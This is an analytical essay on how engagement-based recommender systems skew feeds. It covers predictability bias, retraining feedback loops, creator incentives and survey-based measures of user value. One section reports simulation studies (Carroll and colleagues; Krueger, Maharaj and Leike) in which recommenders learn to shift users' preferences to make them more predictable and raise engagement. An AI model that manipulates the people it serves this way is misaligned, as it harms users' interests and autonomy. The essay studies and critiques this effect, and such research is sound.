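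The researchers also audited Facebook in the United States and India. The News Feed ranked posts from friends of another race or religion lower than users' stated preferences would justify. They found no such bias in "People You May Know", which suggests new friends. Users reported that they scrolled through posts more automatically than they chose friends. This fits the theory, but the two systems also differ in other ways.

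### Outrage can win on average engagement

A feed full of angry posts is not in itself evidence of predictability bias. Smitha Milli and others audited Twitter's ranking in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025). Lerman cites the audit as showing that optimising for engagement can amplify divisive content and leave users less satisfied. Cunningham and colleagues describe an earlier version, in which people rated tweets from their own personalised timelines by whether they wanted to see tweets of that type. Ratings were 0.18 standard deviations lower for political tweets.

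The audit is evidence of a gap between what engagement ranking favours and what people say they want. It doesn't show that Twitter's model predicted reactions to angry tweets more accurately, because such tweets could also rank higher if they get more engagement on average. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study that found people shared posts about their political opponents about twice as often as posts about their own side. Another study they cite found that a tweet was 12% more likely to be shared for each additional word that was both moral and emotional.

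Suppose 2% of users share posts attacking the other party and 1% share posts praising their own. A model that predicts only these two averages can't distinguish between users or between attacks, but it will rank every attack above every piece of praise. Better predictions of who likes praise would help only a little. The platform would gain more by reducing the weight on shares or finding out whether people value the attacks they share.

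Emotional language may still make reactions easier to predict. Software can count angry words, but it can't easily predict from the text of an essay on pensions whose mind the essay will change. This difference is a good reason to take Lerman's premise seriously.

But many quick reactions depend on things the platform doesn't record, such as whether the user is hungry or has just had an argument. Kleinberg and colleagues give a similar example from medicine. Some studies suggest that radiologists make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift, but the algorithms trained on their diagnoses typically have no data on how long the radiologist had been working, so the effect of tiredness can't be distinguished from random noise.

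### Inferring what a user wanted

Kleinberg and colleagues argue that a recommender should try to infer what users want, not just predict what they will do. They call working back from behaviour to a state of mind the inversion problem, and it requires a theory of how states of mind lead to behaviour. They compare it to sonar, where a submarine commander knows only how long a sound takes to return but can use the physics of sound in water to work out how far away an object is.

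Their example is a "smart pantry" that learns what someone eats and orders more of it. The owner used to buy small bags of Doritos because she finishes whatever is in the house. When they are gone, the pantry orders bigger bags. More data would help it predict how many she will eat, but not how many she wants to have eaten.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* turns this into a model. A user looks at one item after another. She gains v from each item while she still wants to be there, and each item costs her W in time she could have spent elsewhere. After each item, she wants to continue with probability q. But each item also has a probability p of hooking her impulsive side, which keeps her going whether or not she wants to. If she visits at all, then

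Expected items seen = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Expected gain = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose v is 1.5, W is 1, q is 0.9 and p is 0.5. She sees 11 items on average and gains 4. A platform can raise the average to 14 items in two ways:

- It can make the content more compulsive, raising p to 0.8, and her gain falls to 1.
- It can keep her interested for longer, raising q to about 0.92, and her gain rises to 5.5.

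If p reached 0.9, she would expect to lose by visiting and would stop altogether.

The platform can't tell from the length of her visits which change it has made, however accurately it predicts that length. The inversion argument therefore applies even if quick reactions and considered judgments are equally predictable, and the case against relying on engagement would hold even if Lerman's premise were false.

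### Clicks have far more labels

Platforms seem to find considered judgments hard to predict. One platform reported a low correlation, about 0.2, for its survey predictions, though Cunningham and colleagues add that higher correlations are possible in certain cases. But platforms have far more labels for clicks and likes than for surveys, which could explain a difference in accuracy even if quick reactions are no more predictable than considered judgments.

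Suppose likes and survey answers are equally predictable, so that a model with unlimited data would reach an R² of 0.30 for both. Suppose also that the gap between the model's R² and 0.30 halves each time the number of labels quadruples. With 10,000 survey answers, R² might be 0.04, a correlation of 0.2. With a million likes, it would be 0.274, a correlation of 0.52. The platform would seem much better at predicting likes only because it had a hundred times as many labels for them. Quadrupling the survey answers to 40,000 would raise their correlation to 0.41.

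Several platforms reported that the same survey model's performance varied between topics, such as cats and politics, and between users. They thought they might need to collect more answers where it performed badly, which is consistent with labels being scarce. The variation also shows that a single figure such as 0.2 can't describe how predictable considered judgments are in general.

Comparing how accurately models predict likes, reposts and replies has a similar problem, because some of these actions are much rarer than others. Average precision, a common measure, is higher when a model puts the posts that got a response nearer the top of a list. A random order scores about the same as the response rate. If 40% of the posts in a test got a like and 3% got a reply, scores of 0.60 for likes and 0.15 for replies would make likes look more predictable, even though the score for likes would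 be only 1.5 times what a random order would get, compared with five times for replies.

It's also hard to say which of these signals is the quick one. A like takes an instant, but someone may spend twenty minutes writing a furious reply.

### A fair comparison

A fair test first needs a definition of "quick". Psychologists disagree about whether people have two distinct systems of thinking or thinking just varies in speed, effort and awareness, which don't always go together, as the furious reply shows. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* uses "system 1" and "system 2" as convenient labels and doesn't rely on the psychology behind them. Kleinberg and colleagues also note that with practice in a familiar setting, people's automatic responses can be better than their deliberate ones.

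The platform can compare how accurately it predicts likes and survey answers for the same impressions (occasions when a user saw a post). Suppose it has 200,000 impressions for which it knows whether the user liked the post and how they answered "Was this worth your time?". Engineers train one model to predict the likes and another to predict the answers, using the same 150,000 impressions, and test both on the remaining 50,000. The likes and answers come from the same people and posts, so a gap in accuracy can't be due to differences between people who answer surveys and people who don't.

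Both models should use the same information about users and posts, and that information shouldn't come from a system already trained on billions of clicks. Even with the same number of labels, one model can have more evidence to learn from. For example, 150,000 impressions with a 5% like rate include only 7,500 likes, while 150,000 evenly split survey answers include 75,000 of each kind. Engineers should therefore repeat the test with about a fifth as many survey answers, which would give the two models roughly equal evidence.

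The last step is to allow for luck in the labels. A label's reliability is the share of its variance that comes from lasting differences and not from chance. For a survey, it is roughly the correlation between two answers that the same person gives about the same post on different days. Even a perfect model can predict only the lasting part, so

Highest possible correlation = √reliability

If a survey has a reliability of 0.5, the ceiling is 0.71, and dividing a measured correlation of 0.2 by that ceiling gives 0.28. The result would be 0.37 with a reliability of 0.3, and 0.22 with a reliability of 0.8. Reliability may well be modest, because workshop participants told Cunningham and colleagues that it is hard to get people to choose anything except 4 or 5 on a five-point scale.

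The correction can matter even more for likes. In the earlier example of liking lectures, even a perfect model had an R² of only 1.9%, which means a reliability of 0.019 and a ceiling of 0.14. A model whose predictions have a correlation of 0.10 with actual likes would have a corrected value of 0.73. The survey therefore looks more predictable than the like before correction (0.20 against 0.10) but much less predictable afterwards (0.28 against 0.73).

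Measuring the reliability of likes is harder. The platform could show some posts again weeks later with the user's earlier response hidden, but users may respond differently to a post they have already seen. Engineers would also need to compare the corrected figures separately for each topic, since an average could hide a gap that exists for politics but not for cats.

Even this test compares pressing a button with answering a question, which differ in more than speed. To isolate the effect of deliberation, a platform could ask everyone the same question about a post but randomly assign some people to answer within a few seconds and others the next day. If the quick answers were still more predictable after correcting for reliability, Lerman's premise would have direct support. If the gap disappeared, the platform could expect to predict considered judgments about as well as quick ones, provided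 it collected enough of them.

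## How training on the system's own output changes the skew

Platforms regularly retrain their models, mostly on data from items that the previous model selected. If a feed shows few lectures, the next model gets few labels for lectures and may make less accurate predictions about them, so the feed could show even fewer. Lerman expects such loops to amplify small initial biases into large inequalities between groups. The same loop can also close a gap, because the type of content with the fewest labels often gains the most from each extra label.

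### When the loop closes the gap and when it widens it

A small model with invented numbers can illustrate both outcomes. As in the earlier example, cooking videos and lectures are equally numerous and equally good, with true responses that have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and an item needs a score above 1.2 to be shown. In each round the platform collects 10,000 labels, which the two types share in proportion to their places in the feed, and it then retrains the model on that round alone. The accuracy for each type depends on its number of labels, n:

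R² = 0.64 × n ÷ (n + k)

With unlimited labels, R² would reach 0.64. The constant k is the number of labels needed to get halfway there, so a large k means the model needs a lot of data.

Suppose k is 1,000 and lectures start with 10% of the labels. R² is then 0.32 for lectures and 0.58 for cooking videos. Because more accurate predictions are more spread out, 5.7% of cooking videos but only 1.7% of lectures score above 1.2. Lectures therefore get 23% of the places, which is far below half but more than twice their share of the labels. In the next round, lectures have about 2,300 labels, their R² rises to 0.45, and their share of places rises to 39%.

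Now suppose k is 10,000 and lectures start with 40% of the labels. R² is 0.18 for lectures and 0.24 for cooking videos. Predictions this weak rarely exceed 1.2, so even this small difference in R² has a large effect on the share of items that score above it, which is 0.25% for lectures and 0.72% for cooking videos. Lectures get 26% of the places, and 4% after the next retraining.

| Lectures' share of places | k = 1,000, starting with 10% of labels | k = 1,000, starting with 3% of labels | k = 10,000, starting with 40% of labels |
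|---|---|---|---|
| After one retraining | 23% | 1.5% | 26% |
| After two | 39% | Under 0.1% | 4% |
| After three | 47% | Almost none | Almost none |
| After four | 49% | Almost none | Almost none |

Each extra label improves the model less than the one before, which helps the type with fewer labels. But in a selective feed, a small advantage in accuracy puts many more items above the cut-off, which helps the type with more labels. When the two types have nearly equal shares, the gap between them widens if 1% more labels would put more than 1% more items above the cut-off. With 5,000 labels for each type, 1% more labels would add about 0.3% more items if k is 1,000 and 2.5% if k is 10,000. The gap widens when k is above about 3,700.

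The outcome therefore depends on how short of data the model is. Lectures that start with 10% of the labels recover when 1,000 labels are enough for a decent prediction, but lectures that start with 40% collapse when 4,000 labels are too few. With k at 1,000, they can still collapse if they start below about 4%.

The model exaggerates the speed of the collapse. If the platform lowered the cut-off so that the feed always showed 3.4% of items, lectures in the last column would fall to 36% and then 31%. Retraining on only the latest round contributes even more to the collapse. If the platform kept all its earlier labels, lectures would fall to 26%, then rise to 27% and 31%. An assessor should therefore ask how much old data goes into each retraining.

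### What happens in simulations and on a real platform

Researchers have mostly studied these loops in simulations, because few can watch a platform retrain its model. An early example, *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017), simulated communities of 100 users who each chose one item at every step. It compared recommenders that trained once with recommenders that retrained at every step on all the data so far.

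When the system was trained only once, similar users' choices became slightly more alike than under ideal recommendations, but the effect soon faded. With repeated retraining, the effect kept growing without benefiting users. Users who benefited least from the recommendations were generally those whose choices had converged most with their nearest neighbour's.

That is a reason for caution about retraining, but it doesn't measure either bias. Users' choices can become more alike without one type of content losing places to another. Chaney and colleagues found that two of their recommenders made users' choices about equally alike, but one concentrated consumption on far fewer items.

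Later simulations started from records of real purchases and listening. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) concluded from Amazon data that the loop makes each person's purchases more varied but concentrates total demand on a few popular products. A few months later, the researchers revised their conclusion about individual variety in *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026). They simulated two years of monthly retraining with eight recommenders, on Amazon data and on listening records from the music site Last.fm, and varied how often users followed a recommendation instead of choosing for themselves.

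At the end of the two years, simulated users who followed more recommendations often had more varied consumption than those who followed fewer. But monthly tracking showed that users' variety fell throughout the period with every recommender. The decline looked similar however often users followed recommendations, so the feedback loop may not be its only cause. When users choose for themselves, 40% of the items they consider are ones they have often chosen before, which would also reduce variety.

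The effect on popular products depended on the recommender. On the Amazon data, one method raised the inequality of demand from 0.71 when users never followed recommendations to 0.95 when they always did, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. Another method increased purchases of niche products. The changes were much smaller on the Last.fm data. In both datasets, concentration grew more slowly over time, so the feedback loop seemed to approach a limit.

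*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) also describes a simulated recommender with two groups of users, in which the loop settles. According to the paper, this loop is hard to classify as amplifying or dampening because neither group was under-represented at the start. But an assessor who finds a stable gap can't assume that the loop is harmless, because the share of places given to lectures would also be stable if it were zero.

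The best field evidence comes from a 2022 campaign in which one of China's largest short-video platforms asked 28 celebrities to record clips reminding viewers to sleep. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) report in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* that, for about a week, the platform raised the clips' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen 10% of its users. The boost stopped for each user once a clip had appeared in their feed.

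Compared with the control group, these users spent 14.75% more time on the app late at night and 2.18% more overall during the campaign. Their use stayed higher for weeks after the boost ended.

Luo and colleagues explain this as an escape from a feedback loop. Before the campaign, the system underestimated how much some users liked celebrity videos and showed them few, so those users had little chance to show their interest. The campaign produced the missing labels, and the updated system then recommended more celebrity content. In the small model, this would be like giving lectures enough labels in one round to pass the threshold above which they recover without help.

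The random assignment makes the increase in use convincing, but the explanation is less certain. Luo and colleagues inferred the change in the recommendation policy from later feeds and behaviour, and did not observe the retraining. The effect also seems large for such a small intervention. A clip appeared in the feeds of 18.5% of the treatment group and 2.3% of the control group. If the clips caused the whole increase, each additional person reached must have added about 13% of an average user's time on the app, after one boosted showing of a clip that generally lasted under 30 seconds. People awake at 3 a.m. probably use the app more than average, so the increase relative to their own use would be smaller.

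The experiment also shows why closing a gap in the data doesn't necessarily serve users better. The system may have detected a real taste for celebrity videos, but some of the people who stayed up watching them may have wished they had gone to sleep.

### How creators respond

Creators add a slower loop, because they can change what they make when the ranking changes. In the two-producer model of Milli and colleagues, the cost of provoking a behaviour rises with the square of the effort. At equilibrium, where neither producer can do better by changing course, both divide their effort by the same rule:

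Effort on a behaviour ∝ its weight ÷ how costly it is to influence

If a reply counts 27 times as much as a like and is three times as hard to provoke, two competing producers each put nine times as much effort into provoking replies as into provoking likes. Their efforts cancel out, so both do this work without gaining an advantage over the other.

Facebook's change to "meaningful social interactions" in 2018 seems to have had this kind of effect. Jonah Peretti, then head of the media company BuzzFeed, warned that it was helping divisive content spread and so rewarding people for making more. According to leaked Facebook documents that Milli and colleagues quote, political parties in Europe felt strongly that the change had "forced them to skew negative in their communications on Facebook", which led them towards more extreme policies.

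These accounts come from people who knew their own traffic figures well, but they are second-hand, and parties have an obvious motive to blame an algorithm for their own attacks. They also concern tone, so they don't show that creators abandon a format because the platform measures it badly. The persistence of short videos on TikTok doesn't settle the question either. Chaney and colleagues mention that Amazon and Netflix now produce content based on data about their customers' behaviour. This could spread a measurement bias from the ranking to the catalogue, but their simulations don't test it.

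A loss of creators could make the skew harder to see. Suppose that k is 1,000, lectures and cooking videos have equal shares of the feed, and then half the lecturers leave. Lectures now make up a third of the available items. They also supply fewer labels, so the model predicts them less well, and their share of the feed settles at about 26%. An assessor who compared 26% with the 33% of items that are lectures would find a modest gap and miss the lecturers who had left.

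An assessor could test whether a ranking change caused creators to switch by comparing what the same creators published in the months before and after it. Creators who get most of their audience from other platforms could serve as a comparison group, since they have less reason to respond.

### Whether systems make users more predictable

Predictability bias changes how often different types of content are recommended, but the computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the stronger claim in *Human Compatible* that the system changes its users. In a passage quoted by Freitas-Groff in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, he argues that the best way for an algorithm to get more clicks is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable". He adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click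 on, and lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

In an example with invented numbers, a user with varied tastes clicks on 10% of the posts in her feed, because the system often mispredicts what she likes. At first she would click on only 6% of posts about a particular political cause, but after seeing five of them she would start to care about it and click on 15%. Over 100 posts, a feed about the cause would get about 14.6 clicks, compared with 10 for a varied feed.

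A system that ranks each post by the chance of an immediate click would never start showing her the cause, because 6% is less than 10%. A system can learn the second strategy only if it is rewarded for later clicks, users' tastes can be shifted, and it has enough data to detect the benefit of shifting them. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes a growing trend, including work by YouTube and Meta, towards reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise total reward over time.

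Carroll and colleagues simulated users whose preferences shift towards whatever they expect the feed to offer. They made users with particular preferences choose less randomly, so that a system could gain by pushing people towards those preferences. They compared a recommender that maximised immediate engagement with one that used reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over the whole simulation.

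| Recommender | Engagement | Value of the chosen items by users' initial preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Long-horizon, with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 |

The long-horizon system got 31% more engagement and moved most users' preferences to the same point. By the users' initial preferences, what they ended up choosing had slightly negative value. The short-sighted system also pushed users in that direction, though less strongly, so a platform can change its users' tastes without any incentive to do so. The penalty prevented most of the shift but reduced the long-horizon system's engagement by 30%.

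Even a model trained only on immediate results can learn to exploit such shifts if another process selects it for long-term results. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows this with a simple prediction task. A model has to guess two random numbers that average zero, so the best guess for each is zero. But if its guess for one of them is above 0.5, the other number stops varying in the next round and becomes easy to predict. Ordinary training doesn't produce this strategy, but models often learned it when the researchers trained many side by side and repeatedly replaced the worst performers with altered copies of the best.

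They then applied the same method to a simulated news feed, in which seeing an article made users more interested in its topic and users who disliked the top article became less likely to return. With the selection process, the recommender became accurate sooner, and the users' interests and the mix of users changed faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left. Compared with ordinary training, the selection process increased these changes only among models more than 60% accurate and reduced them among less accurate ones.

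A platform that keeps whichever version of its model did best in a long A/B test is running this general kind of selection process, since each version gets credit for any change it causes in its own test group. Krueger and colleagues tried moving the models between copies of the environment, so that the benefit of any change a model caused would go to the model that replaced it. This worked on the simple tasks but failed in the simulated news feed. A platform could do the equivalent by often reassigning users between test groups.

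None of this establishes that real platforms make people more predictable. Both teams assumed in their simulated feeds that recommendations change users, and both acknowledge that they built in the incentive. Carroll and colleagues write that the extent of manipulative influence in practice "has yet to be measured". *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) cites two other studies as showing that a recommender can improve its predictions by making users more predictable, but those are also simulations.

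Freitas-Groff accepts that a sophisticated enough system would do what Russell describes but doubts that current ones do. Changing people is hard, so the gain in accuracy would probably be too small to distinguish from noise, and a system can gain far more by showing people what they already like. The point about noise is weaker for the largest platforms. Detecting an effect of 0.001 standard deviations takes about 16 million users per group, by the rule for sample sizes in A/B tests, and some platforms have hundreds of millions. But the system would also have to find out which of countless sequences of posts produced the effect before users' tastes changed for other reasons.

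Freitas-Groff also distinguishes between changing what someone wants and telling her about something she already wants. If the feed introduces a user to a new channel and she watches every later video, she has become more predictable, but her preferences may not have changed. The celebrity clips could have worked this way.

Even a real change in preferences may be welcome. Ashton and Franklin give the example of one author who dislikes mushrooms and wishes he didn't, because he feels he is missing out. They criticise Carroll and colleagues for treating the shifts that would happen under random recommendations as natural, and argue that a system has to learn which changes users want. Someone who took up bookkeeping after watching the lecture might be both easier to predict and happier.

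### Following the loop through several retrainings

To find out whether a loop is widening a gap, an assessor can record the number of labels, R² and the exposure share for each type of content at every retraining. As before, R² should be measured on items the platform showed at random. If the loop is responsible, lectures' labels should drop first, then their R², and then their exposure should drop further. If exposure falls while R² stays the same, a change in the weights or in the supply of lectures is a more likely cause.

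The assessor can then ask the platform to give a fixed share of places to randomly chosen items, and see whether the decline stops. Suppose 10% of places in the small model go to random items, half of them lectures. When k is 1,000 and lectures start with 3% of the labels, their share of all places rises to 6%, 16%, 35% and then 46%, instead of vanishing. When k is 10,000 and lectures start with 40% of the labels, their share still falls to 28%, 11% and finally 5%, and that last 5% comes entirely from the random places.

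A continued decline therefore doesn't rule out a loop, because 500 random labels a round may be too few. If the platform kept the random labels from 20 rounds, lectures would have 10,000 of them and an R² of 0.32, and would get about 35% of the places assigned by rank. The assessor should check that R² has risen before concluding that more data makes no difference.

The test needs two copies of the model, one trained on data that includes the random exposure and one trained on data that doesn't. If half the users get random items but everyone shares one model, the extra labels improve the predictions for both halves, and comparing the two halves will understate the effect of the random exposure.

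Many platforms already show some items in order to learn about them, a practice called exploration. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023) reports live experiments on a large short-video platform in which exploration widened the range of content that could find an audience, and links this to better long-term user experiences. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) suggests directing exploration towards cases where the model is uncertain, to keep disparities from growing.

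But exploration isn't always random. In *Item Level Exploration Traffic Allocation in Large-scale Recommendation Systems*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues at Google (2025) describe a system that sets how many exploratory showings each new item gets, based on a model's prediction of how discoverable the item is. If that model underrates lectures, they may get few of these showings as well. An assessor should ask what share of exploration each type of content receives, and who or what decides it.

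The same records can help test Russell's claim. A rise in R² could mean that the model has improved or that users have become easier to predict. To separate the two, the assessor can test an unchanged model from two years ago on random exposures from then and from now. If the model predicts the same people better now than it did then, their behaviour has become more predictable. Following the same people matters because the average would also rise if less predictable users had left. The assessor would still need a comparison group that had used a different ranking for those two years, since people's habits may settle with age whatever their feed shows them.

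## Choosing a yardstick for what users value

An assessor who suspects that a feed underrates essays needs a measure of how much users value essays that doesn't rely on clicks, likes or watch time. If those records capture the value of videos better than the value of essays, users will appear to prefer videos in any comparison based on them, and the feed will look fair.

At least five other measures are available, and all of them have faults.

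| Yardstick | What it records | Whom or what it misses | How people can game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item-level survey | A verdict on one item the user has just seen | People who ignore surveys, and items the feed never shows | The platform picks a wording that gives convenient answers |
| Stated ideal preference | What someone wishes she wanted to see | Pleasures she thinks are trivial or embarrassing | People give the answer that flatters them |
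| Deliberate control, such as "see less" | A request to change the feed | Nearly everyone, because few people use controls | Groups hide or report their rivals' posts |
| Return visits | Whether the user comes back | Value that gives her no reason to come back | The platform lures people back with notifications |
| Several behaviours, interpreted through one trusted "anchor" | An estimated chance that she valued the item | Value that changes no recorded behaviour | As for controls, if the anchor is one |

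The item-level survey is the best place to start, because the platform can ask about a random sample of the items it shows, regardless of what users did with them. Someone who reads about pensions and scrolls on without tapping anything is as likely to be asked as someone who likes a video.

### From a survey answer to a place in the feed

A platform can also rank by survey answers, even though most posts have none. It asks a random sample of users a question such as "Was this worth your time?", and engineers train a model to predict the answers from data about the post, the user and earlier engagement. The model then predicts how a user would answer for each candidate post, and that prediction enters the value function. Jonathan Stray, who helped organise the industry workshop, said in an interview with Hendrix (2024), *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, that this sounds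 ridiculous but uses the same technology as predicting a click. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop were already using such surveys, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

The survey records value that clicks miss, which reduces observability bias, but predictability bias can return when the model predicts the missing answers. Suppose users value essays and short videos equally, and the model's calibrated predictions correlate with users' real valuations at 0.3 for videos and 0.2 for essays. If the valuations have a standard deviation of 1, the predictions have standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.2. If an item's predicted value must be at least 0.48 above average to be recommended, a video's prediction has to be 1.6 standard deviations above average and an essay's 2.4. About 5.5% of videos and 0.8% of essays meet that cut-off, so videos get 87% of the places.

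A gap of this size is plausible because the model partly relies on engagement to predict the answers. If similar users watched a video to the end and liked it, the model has some evidence of how this user would answer. It has much less evidence for an essay that people read without tapping anything.

An assessor should therefore compare content types using users' actual answers. The platform may offer its model's predicted answers instead, since they cover every user and post, but any errors in its predictions about essays would carry over into the yardstick.

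### Correcting for people who don't answer

Random sampling determines who gets the question but not who answers it. Suppose a platform asks users about 100,000 randomly chosen essay impressions, and heavy users are ten times as likely to answer as light users.

| | Asked | Answered | Said "worth my time" | Weight of each answer | Weighted "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 20,000 | 2,000 (10%) | 800 (40%) | 10 | 8,000 |
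| Light users | 80,000 | 800 (1%) | 560 (70%) | 100 | 56,000 |

Without a correction, 1,360 of the 2,800 answers are positive, or 49%. The usual correction divides each answer by the response rate of its group, so that a light user's answer stands for 100 people and a heavy user's for ten. This gives a weighted total of 64,000 out of 100,000, or 64%. If 60% of both groups say that short videos are worth their time, videos rank well ahead of essays before the correction and slightly behind them after it.

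The correction makes the estimate less precise, because it relies heavily on a few people. A common approximation for the number of equally weighted answers that would be as precise is

Effective sample size = (sum of weights)² ÷ sum of squared weights

This gives 100,000² ÷ 8,200,000, so the 2,800 answers are worth only about 1,220.

More seriously, the correction assumes that light users who answer are like those who don't. People who enjoyed an essay may be more willing to answer questions about it. If 1.4% of the light users who valued the essay answered and only 0.6% of the others did, the same 560 positive and 240 negative answers would come from an evenly split group. The true share for all users would then be 48%, so the correction would have made a nearly correct estimate wrong.

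The answers alone can't show which of these is true. The platform could take a random sample of the people who ignored the question and ask them again in a way that is harder to ignore, perhaps by offering a small payment. If 70% of the light users in that sample also say yes, the correction is probably sound.

Surveying users about items they saw also can't reveal what they would have liked to see. According to Cunningham and colleagues, YouTube has partly addressed this with a broader survey about the whole homepage. One of the complaints users can tick is that there are too few videos from new topics or channels.

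### What platforms have reported

The first three deployments in the next table come from Cunningham and colleagues' review, which relies on leaked Facebook documents and YouTube's own publications. The fourth, on Facebook's short-video feed, comes from Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026).

| Deployment | What the platform added to the ranking | Effect on users | Content that gained or lost |
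|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, by 2019 | Predicted answers to a question about the video | No figure | No figure |
| Facebook, political posts, 2020 | Predicted "worth your time" answers | No figure | Views of misinformation down 12% in a 15-day test |
| Facebook, 2022 | Predicted dislikes | "Worth your time" up 3.3%, "helps to understand political issues" up 3.9%, "leads to useful political discussions" up 4.3% | "Viral inflammatory content" down 8–10% |
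| Facebook Reels, published January 2026 | Predicted answers about how well a video matches the user's interests | Higher engagement, retention and satisfaction | More "niche, high-quality content" |

Most of these are the companies' own figures, which outsiders can't check. They also have different weaknesses. Ratings in YouTube's survey were usually 4s and 5s, so one version offered mostly superlatives, from "not good" through "very good" up to "absolutely outstanding", to let people distinguish a decent video from a wonderful one.

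The Facebook test of 2020 suggests that predicted survey answers can push misinformation down, but some of the 12% effect may be unrelated to the survey. Adding any new term to a value function reduces the relative influence of engagement. If false political posts were at the top because they got many comments, replacing the survey prediction with a random number might also have moved some of them down. Facebook could have tested this with a third group of users whose ranking used the same predictions shuffled between posts.

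The Reels survey comes closest to testing predictability bias, since niche videos are hard to place for a model with little data. PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026) reports that Meta asks users at random times in the feed, "How well does this video match your interests?", and offers five possible answers. According to Endigest, which publishes automated summaries of engineering posts, Meta corrects the answers for sampling and non-response, reduces them to a yes or no, and trains a small model on top of its main ranking model.

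*Meta's New Reels Algorithm Prioritises "True Interest" Over Engagement* (Lakhani, 2026) reports that precision rose from 48.3% with the traditional signals to 63.2% with the survey model. Precision here is the share of the system's predicted matches that users say match their interests. Social Media Today gives the second figure as more than 70%, which may refer to a different measure of accuracy. The figures measure how well Meta can identify matching videos, not how much the feed changed.

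A video can also match a user's interests without being worth her time. Someone who follows politics closely might truthfully say that an infuriating video matches her interests and still wish she hadn't watched it. In the same post, Meta acknowledges that it still needs to serve users with sparse histories better and reduce bias in how it samples and delivers the survey. The first problem is predictability bias as it affects users, since the survey model has the least data on people who seldom tap anything.

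In 2024, Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that ranking by item-level surveys improves retention, although several platforms had told them privately that at least one of their survey models correlated with retention. Meta has since claimed such a gain in its post, but it doesn't break the gain down by type of content, so an assessor can't tell whether the survey narrowed a gap between equally valuable types.

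### What people would ideally want

A platform can also ask people what they wish they wanted, rather than asking about posts they have seen. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023), Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues first had 898 people rate 52 posts of news articles by how much they "actually" and "ideally" wanted to read each one. They used these ratings to train two sets of models. In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants rated 42 of the posts. Each then got one recommendation from the remaining ten, depending on their group: the article they would most want to read, the one they would ideally most want to read, or a random one.

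The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the first two recommendations would have been different articles.

| Outcome | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed it (1–7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading (1–7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent (1–7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |
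| Would use the service again (1–7) | 3.30 | 3.48 |

The ideal-preference model ranked personal finance tips higher than the other model did and ranked a story about a paternity scandal lower. A platform that compared the two models on clicks would have kept the scandal story higher in the ranking.

The experiment also bears on Lerman's premise that quick reactions are easier to predict than considered judgments. Khambatta and colleagues trained models of actual and ideal preferences on the same people and articles, and the two sets of models were about equally accurate, with typical errors of 29.9 and 29.5 points out of 100 respectively. Personalised recommendations beat giving everyone the most popular article by 6.6 points for actual preferences but by only 3.2 for ideal ones, which suggests that people's ideal preferences were, if anything, more alike than their actual ones. But people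 gave both ratings on a slider in a survey, so neither rating was the kind of quick reaction a feed records.

The size of the benefit may not carry over to a real feed. The researchers picked the ten articles because they produced large differences between actual and ideal preferences. In the training data, choosing the ideal article over the tempting one would have lowered actual preference by 4 points and raised ideal preference by 15, an unusually favourable trade-off. Everyone also had to read the recommended article, including the 60% in the ideal group who had not chosen it. The main results held both for people who had chosen the article and for those who hadn't, but on a phone most of the second group would have scrolled past it.

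Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, illustrate that problem with a DVD. One of them ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, which is nearly four hours long, and returned it four months later, unwatched. He or she finally saw it on a 15-hour flight. Their model distinguishes an item's enrichment, the value the user would get from it, from its temptation, its pull at the moment of choosing. The user picks the item with the highest

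Choice score = λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

where λ is the weight she gives to enrichment. Ratings follow the same formula with a higher λ, because people usually think harder when they rate something than when they choose it. A rating is therefore a better guide than a click, but temptation can still distort it.

Suppose a lecture has an enrichment of 8 and a temptation of 2, while a gossip video has 4 and 9. With a λ of 0.3, a user's choice scores are 3.8 for the lecture and 7.5 for the gossip video, so she watches the gossip video. If λ rises to 0.7 when she rates them in a survey, the lecture scores higher, by 6.2 to 5.5. But if λ rises only to 0.6, the gossip video still scores higher, by 6.0 to 5.6, and the survey has the same error as the viewing data it was meant to correct.

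### Controls such as "see less"

Someone who taps "see less" wants her feed to change, so the tap is harder to misread than a pause or a click. According to Social Media Today, for example, "Show Less" on Facebook's Reels temporarily lowers a video's ranking score. But hardly anyone uses such controls. Stray told Hendrix that 1% or 2% of users do.

Low use of feed controls doesn't show that people are content with their feeds. Cunningham and colleagues quote an internal Meta document on hiding like counts. Only 0.72% of people hid them when they had to switch the option on, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default. One platform increased the use of its controls as much as tenfold by making them easier to find. An assessor who compares "see less" rates between essays and videos should therefore check that the button is equally visible on both.

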